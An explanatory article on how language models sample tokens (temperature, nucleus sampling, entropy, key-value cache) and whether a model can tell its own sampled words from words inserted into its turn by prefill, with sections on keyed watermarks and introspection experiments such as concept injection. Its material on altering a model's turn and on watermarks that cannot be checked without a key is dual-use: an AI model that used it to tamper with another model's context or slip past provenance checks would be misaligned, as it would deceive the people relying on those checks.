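# Why a language model's context carries no record of which tokens were sampled by chance

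## How a language model chooses its next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate, much smaller program called the sampler uses these probabilities to choose one token, usually with the help of a random number, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text. ChatGPT and Claude write everything this way, one token at a time.

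Because the network and the sampler are separate, it is not obvious what a model can later infer about its own earlier choices. If an odd word appears in the middle of an answer, the network may have assigned it the highest probability, or it may have assigned it a 2% probability and the sampler happened to draw it. People tend to confuse how improbable a word was with whether a random draw put it there, but the two don't match as often as one might expect.

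### The generating loop

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. Raschka (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which becomes the five numbers 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The network takes in these five numbers, and the sampler returns 19846, the number for "Berlin". The software appends 19846 to the list, so the next pass starts from six numbers.

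Between input and output, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. That is a long list. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, give the vocabulary of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a mid-sized open model, as 131,072 tokens. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If token *i* has logit $l_i$, its probability is

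$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

For example, a model with a vocabulary of only four tokens, A, B, C and D, might give them logits of 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, which is the probability the network gives each possible next token before any sampling settings are applied.

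The sampler can choose a token by giving each one a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the token's probability. A covers 0 to 0.50, B covers 0.50 to 0.80, C covers 0.80 to 0.95, and D covers the rest. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it, so a draw of 0.83 picks C. Over 10,000 draws, A would come up about 5,000 times and D about 500. Some samplers instead add random noise to the logits and pick the token with the highest total, which gives each token the same probability as the first method.

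The software appends C to the input, and C alone. The 0.83 and the four probabilities do not go with it.

### Positions, layers and the cache

Nearly all current models are Transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers, called an internal state, for each token in the input. Each token has a position, counted from the start of the text. The state at a position starts as a list of numbers that represents the token there, and a stack of layers, often several dozen, updates it in turn. After the last layer, one more step computes the logits from the state at the final position.

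Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. At each position *i* the layer computes three lists of numbers from the state: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys at that position and at all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix the values:

$$\text{update}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

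Here *d* is the length of a key. The sums stop at *i*, so a later token never affects the state at an earlier position.

The model therefore predicts each token from the position before it. In the Berlin example, the word "is" occupies position 5, and the state there yields the probabilities for position 6. Once the sampler has picked "Berlin", the network starts a fresh state at position 6 from the token's number. The state from which it predicted "Berlin", which we call the stored prediction, remains at position 5. Later positions can read parts of it through attention, using its keys and values, but they cannot directly access the logits, which the network computes only after the last layer.

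Keys and values at earlier positions depend only on the tokens up to that point, so they stay the same as the text grows. The software stores them in the key-value cache and computes only the newest position on each pass, which avoids a great deal of arithmetic. The cache holds nothing that the tokens do not already determine. Anyone with the same model and the same tokens could delete it and rebuild it, apart from tiny rounding differences.

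### Greedy decoding, and why samplers draw at random

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, uses no random numbers. It takes the most probable token at every step, so in the four-token example it always picks A. Beam search is more thorough, keeping several candidate continuations at once and ending with the most probable one it has found.

Choosing the most probable text works tolerably well in translation or summarising, where the input tightly limits the output, but it fails badly in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in an Andean valley. When they used beam search with 32 candidates to find a probable continuation, the output got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition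 raised the probability of the next one.

Sampling from the full distribution failed in the opposite way, producing gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together take up too large a share of the probability. In the four-token example, D has one chance in twenty, so if every step of a 200-token passage had the same odds, the sampler would pick D about ten times. Each D then stays in the context and makes a sensible continuation less likely.

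Samplers deal with this by changing the distribution before they draw from it.

### Temperature

Temperature, written *T*, is a number by which the sampler divides every logit before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature *T* is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and dividing by their sum, 0.365, gives 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007, so the most likely token becomes more likely and the rest less likely. At *T* = 2, taking square roots and rescaling gives a flatter distribution of 0.379, 0.294, 0.208 and 0.120.

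The same random number can give a different token when the temperature changes. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.83 gave C. At temperature 0.5, A and B together cover the line up to 0.932, so 0.83 falls on B.

| Sampler setting | A | B | C | D | Token for a draw of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | C |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | B |
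| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | C |
| Temperature 1, nucleus cut at 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | B |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (no draw) |

As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and software treats a setting of exactly 0 as greedy decoding. Outputs can still vary at that setting, usually because of rounding. Hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. This is a kind of chance, but it doesn't come from sampling. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warned developers in early 2025 that results at temperature 0.0 would not be fully deterministic.

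The effect of temperature depends on the task. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found no significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, although the wording of the answers varied more as the temperature rose. Above 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly, reaching zero at around 1.6.

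Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied single questions in much finer detail, typically drawing 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2, for four models. Most questions fell into one of two patterns. In the first, the model is always right at temperature 0 and becomes less reliable as the temperature rises. In the second, it is always wrong at temperature 0, and its chance of being right rises to a peak at some higher temperature and then falls. In the second pattern, the most probable tokens lead to a wrong answer and the model can reach the right one only by sampling a less likely token along the way, so an unlikely token is not necessarily a mistake.

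### Nucleus sampling

Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail without removing it. Holtzman and colleagues proposed cutting it off. Their method, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, discards the rest, and rescales what remains. If $V^{(p)}$ is that set and $p'$ is its total probability, the new probability of a token *x* is

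$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/p' & \text{if } x \in V^{(p)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If *p* is 0.9 in the example, A and B reach only 0.80, so C is also kept, which brings the total to 0.95 and leaves D out. Dividing by 0.95 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. A and B now cover the line up to 0.842, so the draw of 0.83 picks B instead of C. C was still available, but the cut widened the intervals for A and B and moved C's interval to the right.

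An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single number suits every context. When hundreds of words would do about equally well, a small *k* makes the text bland. When only one or two make sense, a large *k* lets in bad candidates, and rescaling raises their probabilities. The nucleus changes size with the distribution, typically holding between one and a thousand tokens.

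In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical explanation of why discarding the least likely tokens can help even when the model's probabilities are good. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so even a token that could not come next gets some probability. They proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that all remaining tokens have a true probability above zero.

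Samplers can combine temperature with a cutoff on cumulative probability, and then the order matters. If the sampler applies a temperature of 0.5 first and then cuts at 0.9, A and B together reach 0.932, so only they remain, with probabilities of 0.735 and 0.265. If it cuts first, C also remains and ends up with a probability of 0.062. A random draw of 0.95 then selects B in the first case and C in the second. Software packages differ on the order, so the same settings can give different results.

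### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in bits:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

A token with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. In the example, A has 1 bit, B 1.74, C 2.74 and D 4.32. Surprise is always calculated from the probability *P* in the next-token distribution, before temperature or any cut is applied, so the surprise of C is 2.74 bits whatever the sampler's settings.

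Entropy is the average surprise to expect from a distribution, weighting each token by its own probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy for the four tokens is 1.65 bits. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. That maximum is 2 bits for four tokens and 17 bits for Mistral-Small's 131,072 tokens. As Moslonka and colleagues point out, entropy does not depend on which token the sampler picked. It measures how uncertain the choice was before sampling, while surprise measures how unlikely the sampled token was.

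At temperature 1, the average surprise of the drawn tokens equals the entropy, 1.65 bits. At other temperatures the two differ. Tokens drawn at temperature 0.5 have an average surprise of 1.31 bits, and those drawn at temperature 2 average 1.98 bits, so someone with only the text can try to estimate the temperature that produced it. Holtzman and colleagues used a closely related measure, perplexity (2 raised to the average surprise), to compare decoding methods on 5,000 generated passages of up to 200 tokens each. Beam search and top-k sampling produced text that was more predictable than human writing, sampling from the full distribution produced text that was more surprising, and nucleus sampling came closest.

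A token's surprise is not enough to tell whether it was drawn at random. At a point in a story where 200 adjectives would fit about equally well, each has a probability near 0.005. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, which has a surprise of about 7.6 bits even though no random number was used. Words that a person typed can be just as surprising. A random draw can also produce a token with low surprise. A random number of 0.20 picks A, the most probable token, and this is as much a random draw as the one that picked C.

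Many interfaces can return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen token and a few top alternatives, but these may not be the probabilities the sampler used. Moslonka and colleagues note that vLLM, a common program for running open models, and OpenAI's interface typically compute them from the raw logits, as though the temperature were 1, whatever temperature the sampler used. Suppose the sampler runs at temperature 0.5 and picks token C. The interface returns the natural logarithm of 0.15, which is −1.90, but the sampler gave C a probability of 0.062, whose logarithm is −2.79. The returned figure is correct for computing surprise, but not for computing how likely the sampler was to pick C.

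The short list of alternatives can cover nearly all of the probability. In 180,000 tokens that Moslonka and colleagues generated with Mistral-Small, the candidates outside the top ten usually had a combined probability of less than one ten-thousandth.

### What users can still change

Companies that sell access to leading models have been removing these controls. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature or top_p (the usual name for the nucleus threshold) and does not return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove all three unless reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it answers, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that value, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

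Anthropic also restricts sampling settings on its newer models. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave out temperature, top_p and top_k on Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. The model also rejects prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top_p to be 0.99 or unset, according to Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5.1* page. If those are also the defaults, the sampler draws from something very close to the raw next-token distribution. Some older models have looser limits. A November entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values.

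Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, likewise fixes the temperature of Kimi K2.6 and holds its top_p at 0.95. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can choose these settings freely, as Orly and colleagues did. Experiments that vary the temperature therefore tend to use open or older models. With a model like GPT-6 Astra, an outsider cannot even look up how improbable a token was.

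### Where the random number comes from

The 0.83 in the example would normally come from a random number generator, which is an ordinary program. The generator produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same number, called a seed, so a fixed seed makes sampling reproducible.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how newer Claude models choose each token using a secret key and the few words before it, instead of a random number generator. Anthropic adopted this method to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models whose text carries the watermark. In the four-token example, A would still come up about half the time, and a reader would not notice a difference. But someone with the key can check whether the choices in a passage fit those the key would have produced, and so estimate how likely it is that Claude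 helped write it.

The check needs a fair amount of text because each choice gives little or no evidence. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", nearly all the probability is on "Mathematica". A sampler at temperature 1 still draws a random number there, but almost any number would result in the same word.

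## The case that nothing about the random draw survives in the context

When the sampler draws 0.83 and picks C, the software adds a single number to the context, C's position in the vocabulary. On the strictest view, that number is all the model receives from this step. The model might later compute that C was unlikely, but it cannot determine that a random draw selected C, or that a draw of 0.79 would have selected B.

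### What the software throws away

The four probabilities always disappear first, as soon as the sampler has read them, followed by the settings and then the random number, which the sampler discards after using it. The context doesn't show that the temperature was 1 rather than 0.5, or that a nucleus cut removed D, unless a developer mentions it in the prompt.

Sampling a single token often uses many random numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a company really runs the model it advertises, notes that most current software for running models, including vLLM, samples by adding noise to the logits. Every token in the vocabulary gets its own noise value, so Mistral-Small needs 131,072 random numbers for each token it writes, and none of them appear in the context.

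Faults in the sampler also leave no record in the context. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks stopped the sampler from picking the most likely tokens. Thai and Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. On the next pass, the network processed those characters as ordinary context, with nothing to mark them as the result of a fault.

### The only route from the draw to later states

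Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, put the argument in exact form. They wanted to know how a given sentence would have read if a slightly altered model had written it with the same luck, so they had to separate the luck from the model. They did this by giving every random quantity its own variable outside the network:

$$H_t = E\,h(w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}) + b, \qquad w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[H_t(w) + U_t(w)\big]$$

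Here *h* is the network's final state after reading the tokens so far, *E* and *b* turn that state into the logits $H_t$, and $U_t(w)$ is the noise on token *w* at step *t*. The noise appears only in the equation for the token $w_t$, so it affects the next logits only through $w_t$. Sampling settings fit the same scheme, since a temperature or a nucleus cut is a fixed operation applied to the logits before the noise.

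Since the tokens and the weights determine every later state, the states cannot contain a fact about the draw that the tokens lack:

$$P(U_t \mid \text{tokens, later states}) = P(U_t \mid \text{tokens})$$

Later tokens don't show whether C was sampled by chance either. If C leads to a clumsy sentence, the clumsiness comes from C and from later draws, which are independent of the draw that produced C.

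### How much a token reveals about the draw

The token is still evidence about the random number. Someone who sees C, and knows the four probabilities and that the sampler ran at temperature 1 with the segments in order, can conclude that the number lay between 0.80 and 0.95. Every value in that range is equally likely, so a draw of 0.801, just above B's segment, is indistinguishable from one of 0.949, just below D's.

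Seeing C narrows the range from a length of 1 to a length of 0.15, which gives $-\log_2 0.15 = 2.74$ bits about the draw. This is also the surprise of C. Seeing A gives 1 bit and seeing D gives 4.32. The average, weighted by how often each token comes up, is 1.65 bits, the entropy of the distribution. If the random number has 24 binary digits, the token reveals 1.65 of the 24 bits on average, and the rest are permanently lost.

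A token's surprise matches the information it gives about the random draw at temperature 1 with no truncation. Under other settings the two differ, because surprise comes from the model's next-token distribution, while the draw uses the distribution those settings have altered.

| Sampler setting | Draws that give C | What C reveals about the draw | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.800 to 0.950 | 2.74 bits | 1.65 bits |
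| Temperature 0.5 | 0.932 to 0.993 | 4.02 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Temperature 2 | 0.673 to 0.880 | 2.27 bits | 1.89 bits |
| Temperature 1, nucleus cut at 0.9 | 0.842 to 1 | 2.66 bits | 1.43 bits |
| Greedy decoding | none | C never comes up | 0 bits |

Someone who sees C and doesn't know which of the four random settings applied can say only that the number was above 0.67.

When a sampler adds noise to the logits, the text likewise doesn't determine what the noise was. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the chosen token with a method they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with an average of 0.58. In the four-token example, the winning total of logit plus noise averages 3.57, whichever token wins. C's logit is 1.10, so when C wins, its noise averages 2.47, well above the distribution's average. When A wins, its noise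 averages only 1.27. The method draws a total for C from the right distribution, then draws noise for the other tokens that keeps their totals below C's. Running it again gives different values that are just as consistent with the text.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) includes a cruder way to do the same thing: repeatedly draw fresh sets of noise and keep only those under which the observed outcome wins. If the outcome is C, about 15 in every 100 sets would be kept. Nothing in the text identifies the set the sampler used.

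A reader also can't tell from the text what kind of sampler produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two procedures can produce identical probabilities and still differ in what they would have produced under other conditions. Suppose the sampler wrote C at temperature 1, and the question is whether the same randomness would have produced C at temperature 0.5. If the sampler uses one random number on a line, the answer is yes in 12% of cases, because only draws from 0.932 to 0.95 give C at both temperatures. If it uses Gumbel noise, the answer is yes in 41% of cases. So even a model that knew its own probabilities perfectly could not say whether it would have written C at the lower temperature with the same randomness.

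The backwards method can find suitable noise even for text that no sampler produced. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies it to student writing, recovering noise that would have made a language model produce the observed words, and then replays that noise with a different target score in the prompt.

### Does the cache hold anything more?

The key-value cache is the most obvious possible exception. It stores the network's intermediate results from when it produced each token, including the prediction that gave C a probability of 0.15. The objection is that a pasted-in word has no such history.

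Pasted text goes through the same computation as generated text. When the software receives pasted text, it runs the network over every position, and the state just before a pasted word is a prediction of the next token, as it would be in generated text. (The next section covers what a model can read from that prediction.) Karvonen and colleagues write that reading a block of text and generating it token by token perform the same mathematical operations, although reading the block is often three to five times faster. The cached states are therefore the same whenever the tokens are the same.

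The tokens have to include the role markers, the special tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A word in the user's message follows different markers than the same word in the model's turn, so it produces different states, but that difference is visible in the text. Prefill removes it by placing someone else's words after the marker that opens the model's turn.

Karvonen and colleagues ran into the same limit with a method that compresses a model's internal states into short fingerprints, which a checker can recompute from the text and compare. If a provider has secretly rounded the model's weights to four bits to save money, two output tokens are enough to detect it almost perfectly. Yet the fingerprints can't be used to check the sampling, because a dishonest provider could write any text at all, run the network over it, and get a perfect score. Matching states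 establish what the paper calls "reconstructability", meaning that some pass of the network over this text yields these states, but not that a sampler drew the words from the network's probabilities.

### Rounding differences

The states match only up to rounding, which leaves open whether the rounding could carry a clue about the draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the differences to batching. Servers process many users' requests together, and the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is, even though the computation is deterministic for a given batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also lists the number and version of the graphics chips as causes.

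Using the cache also changes the order of addition. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached and recomputed predictions on grade-school maths problems, using three open models with 600 problems each and 32 steps per problem. The chosen token differed at a rate of 1.03% to 1.15% with 16-bit numbers and never with 32-bit numbers. They also report that all 31,500 pairs of longer runs ended in different text. A rate near 1% would make only about three-quarters of 128-token runs diverge, so something else in that comparison probably contributed.

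In principle, then, words that the software generated one at a time may have slightly different rounding from words that it read in as a block. This is the most plausible remaining way a model could distinguish its own words from pasted ones, but it is a weak one. The rounding depends on the batch and the order of addition, and the random number affects neither, so greedy decoding leaves the same rounding as sampling. If a server deletes the cache between two messages and rebuilds it from the text, the model's own words get the same rounding as pasted ones.

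Engineers are also removing much of the variation. *CoRun* (2026) reports a test in which each of 32 prompts ran alone and then in a batch of 32, at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed and up to eight output tokens. The tokens and their log-probabilities were identical both times for all three models tested. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, another program for running open models, can run fully deterministic inference while still reusing cached states. Sampling on such systems is as random as before, but the rounding no longer varies with the other requests on the server.

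### An unlucky draw and an inserted word

Suppose the sampler picks the token C in one conversation. In a second conversation, identical up to that point, a person types C in the same place in the model's turn. Rounding aside, the model now has the same input in both, so if someone asks whether C was its own word, it answers yes with the same probability *q* in both. It is right with probability *q* in the first conversation and 1 − *q* in the second, which averages to one half. A larger model or better training can change *q* but not the average.

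The argument applies only when the inserted words are the same as the ones the sampler would have drawn. If they differ, the words themselves are evidence of where they came from. Say an experimenter inserts half the words, picking A, B, C or D with a chance of one in four each. D is then five times as likely to have come from the experimenter as from the sampler (0.25 against 0.05), while A is twice as likely to have come from the sampler. Someone who knew the sampler's four probabilities would do best by attributing A and B to the sampler and C and D to the experimenter. This rule would be right 65% of the time. It would also misattribute one in five of the words the sampler drew, because it depends only on how improbable a word was and can't distinguish an unlucky draw of D from an inserted one.

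The blogger kindgracekind discusses a similar case, in which someone changes "You're absolutely right" to "You're absolutely wrong" halfway through an answer by Claude. When the model's distribution over the next word is fairly flat, an inserted word may be as probable as the sampled one. Later sections take up the empirical question of how models respond to inserted words.

### Why pretraining does not fill the gap

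A model might still learn something general about where words come from if its training data contained that information. Pretraining, the longest stage of training, consists of predicting the next token in a large collection of text, and the training program penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the token that came next. The collection doesn't record how each token was produced. A deliberate choice, a typing error, a phone's autocomplete suggestion and another model's random draw all appear in it the same way. Text written by language models is now common on the web, so the data probably contain many unlabelled random draws.

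When a person writes an unexpected word, there is usually a reason for it, and the following sentences often make the reason clear. A model trained on human text has therefore learned to continue as though the unexpected word was intended. This helps it predict human writing, but may even mislead it when the word came from a random number generator.

Later training does involve the model's own samples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training makes the better ones more likely. The training software often keeps the probability of each drawn token to calculate the update, but it does not put those probabilities in the model's input. Developers could in principle train a model on text with a note after every token saying how it was chosen, but the model would then be learning to read the notes.

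### Log-probabilities written back into the context

Some developers do provide such notes. *Entropy-Guided Loop* (Correa and de Matos, 2025) describes a program that puts some of the discarded probabilities back into the context. A small OpenAI model, 4.1-mini, writes a draft, and the program collects the log-probabilities and looks for signs of uncertainty, such as three or more tokens with a probability below one half, or a single token where the entropy over the top alternatives is above about 2.2 bits. In a sentence that begins "AGI is", for example, the next word could be "likely" (28%), "unlikely" (25%), "possible" (20%), "uncertain" (15%) or "improbable" (12%). If the program finds enough uncertainty, it writes a report listing the uncertain tokens, their probabilities and the alternatives, and the model revises its draft with the report in its context.

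The program triggered a revision for about 31% of drafts, and quality rose by 16 percentage points over a single pass. Some of that gain may come from having a second try, but leaving the alternatives out of the report while still flagging the same tokens lowered quality by 4.9%. The model benefited from seeing the alternatives even though the network had computed them itself a moment earlier.

In the four-token example, a report like this would list C at 0.15, A at 0.50 and B at 0.30. The model could then read how surprising C was from its context instead of recovering it from its internal states. It still wouldn't have the random number that selected C, but the software could easily save that too. *Gumbel Machine* relies on a program's ability to store the noise and reuse it. A developer could then write the number, "0.83", into the prompt. The independence argument still holds, because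 the record reaches the model as tokens that somebody chose to add. With models such as GPT-6 Astra, which return no log-probabilities, only the company could add those probabilities to the context.

### Samplers that use a secret key

Watermarking is a more serious exception. The independence argument depends on the noise at each step being unrelated to the earlier tokens. A keyed sampler, like the one that newer Claude models use, calculates its noise from those tokens and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recalculate the noise, so it doesn't need to be stored.

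*Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) describes a simple version. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a repeatable way, takes the last few tokens and the key and gives each token *i* in the vocabulary a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the highest value of

$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability. Suppose the scores are 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.90 for C and 0.20 for D. The values come to 0.16, 0.03, 0.50 and almost 0, so the sampler picks C. With the same key and the same preceding tokens it will pick C every time. Across many different preceding texts, C still wins 15% of the time.

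Someone with the key can look up the score of C, which is 0.90. Scores average 0.5 in text unrelated to the key. In watermarked text, a chosen token with probability *p* has an average score of 1/(1 + *p*), which is 0.67 for A, 0.87 for C and 0.95 for D. A token that was certain to come next averages 0.5 and so provides no evidence. Checking the text doesn't require the probabilities. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) presents a related method whose detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. The detector lines the text up with a sequence of random numbers from the key and calculates how often unrelated text would fit at least as well.

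Someone with the key, the model and the full context can do much better by recomputing which token the sampler must have picked. Karvonen and colleagues tested the equivalent with ordinary random seeds, using three open models and about a million tokens per configuration. A checker with the right seed reproduced more than 98% of the tokens exactly, and rounding accounted for the rest. They could tell within 100 to 500 tokens if the provider had used the wrong seed. Such a checker can usually tell a pasted word from a drawn one, unless the pasted word is the one the sampler would have drawn. Without the seed, a checker has to rely on a measure like average surprise, which is easy to manipulate. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded model until its average matched the genuine one, detection by that method fell to near chance.

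This kind of sampling is already widespread. According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, Google DeepMind has watermarked Gemini's text with its SynthID method since 2024, and Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it cannot reliably limit the watermark to Europe. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Claude's method builds on the published version of SynthID. OpenAI plans to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU and to let API developers opt in, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026).

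None of this helps the model, because the sampler has the key and the network does not. The strongest watermarks, such as those Mazor, Morgan and Pass study in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, are undetectable in a strict sense, meaning that no feasible computation can distinguish the marked text from ordinary output without the key. A network without the key therefore can't detect the watermark in its own text either.

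Weaker watermarks may leave more evidence in the context. One common type, which *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments* also describes, uses the key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" and slightly raises the logits of green tokens, so the model picks them more often. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) argues that many existing watermarks are detectable and that an algorithm could learn their patterns from examples. A model trained on enough text with one such watermark might pick up the pattern, and a word that broke it would then be suspect, though the evidence from any single word would be very weak.

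Ordinary random number generators allow a similar exception. If the seed is one of about 4.3 billion possibilities, a few dozen tokens at 1.65 bits each contain enough information in principle to identify it, and the seed determines every draw in the passage. Finding it would mean trying the seeds one by one, using the model's probabilities and the sampler's settings. A network that reads the text once and predicts the next word has no realistic way to do that. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that most people can't check a watermark either, because the companies tightly control the keys and detectors.

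## The case that a model can recover its surprise from the stored prediction

The software discards the four probabilities and the random number, but parts of the prediction stay in the cache after the step that chose C. A model could therefore estimate how improbable the new token was by comparing it with what it had predicted.

Three writers have made versions of this argument. Grace Kind, who blogs as kindgracekind, worked through a single example. The pseudonymous writer janus argued more generally that Transformers can read their own earlier states. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a mechanism for the comparison in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). None of this would recover the random number used in sampling. The tokens determine the cached states, so a model could in principle get the same estimate by reprocessing the text, and the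 stored prediction would only save computation.

### From one position to the next

In kindgracekind's example, "You're absolutely right" becomes "You're absolutely wrong". Suppose "You're" is at position 1 and "absolutely" at position 2, so the swapped word is at position 3. The comparison would then go as follows.

1. At position 2, the layers build up a prediction for position 3. Well before the last layer, the state there already points mostly to "right".
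2. Each layer computes keys and values from the state at position 2 as it stands at that depth, and the software caches them.
3. The sampler picks "right", and the experimenter replaces it with "wrong" before the next pass.
4. The network starts a new state at position 3 from the token "wrong". In one of the later layers, attention at position 3 reads the keys and values from position 2 and copies over a trace of "right".
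5. The state at position 3 now contains both the word that arrived and the word the network had predicted. The remaining layers can register the mismatch, use it in predicting position 4, and leave it in the cache for later positions to read.

If nobody interferes and the sampler itself picks "wrong", steps 4 and 5 are exactly the same.

The comparison can cover more than one token. In a later post, kindgracekind points out that "wrong" also fits badly with the network's prediction after "You're", and that each new token in a generated passage more or less agrees with the predictions at all the earlier positions. kindgracekind calls this continuity the "expectation-result flow". An inserted word would interrupt it, and several in a row would interrupt it more.

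For step 4 to work, the prediction at position 2 has to form some layers before the last one. Attention in layer 40 at position 3 can read only what layers 1 to 39 produced at position 2, and the comparison then takes at least part of another layer.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured when the prediction forms in eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For every layer they trained a lens, a simple map from that layer's state to a guess at the next token. In the first fifth of the layers, on average, the network assembles a set of candidates, and the share of positions where its eventual choice is already the top candidate rises from 20% to 35%. Over roughly the next three-fifths it narrows the candidates down. In the last fifth it converts the chosen candidate into the form the final step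 uses to compute the logits. Deeper models use nearly all their extra layers for the narrowing.

That leaves the last layers, where the next position could read a nearly settled prediction, but in an unfamiliar form. When Lombardo and colleagues applied the model's own final scoring step to the earlier states, without the trained map, they could see almost nothing of the prediction until the last phase. An attention head that uses the stored prediction must have learned its own way of decoding it.

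### Reading earlier states in general

Janus's argument concerns the number of routes that information can take. At a single position it moves up through the layers, and through keys and values it moves right, to later positions. The moves can come in any order, so between two points that are *n* layers and *m* positions apart there are

$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

different routes. For points three layers and two positions apart that makes 10, and for points twenty layers and twenty positions apart it makes about 138 billion. Janus concludes that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from introspecting on its earlier states.

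This seems right, but the number of routes shows only that a connection exists, and leaves open whether training has made it carry anything useful. The routes that matter for the surprise of the latest token go one position to the right, and there are only 21 of those across twenty layers.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect something in its earlier states that is absent from the text. They used concept injection, which adds a pattern representing a chosen concept to a model's internal state. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, processed the opening exchange of a conversation, they added the pattern for one of nine concepts, such as "death" or "bread", to layers 21 to 42. They then stopped adding it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the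 injection, so only the cached keys and values could change the model's answer.

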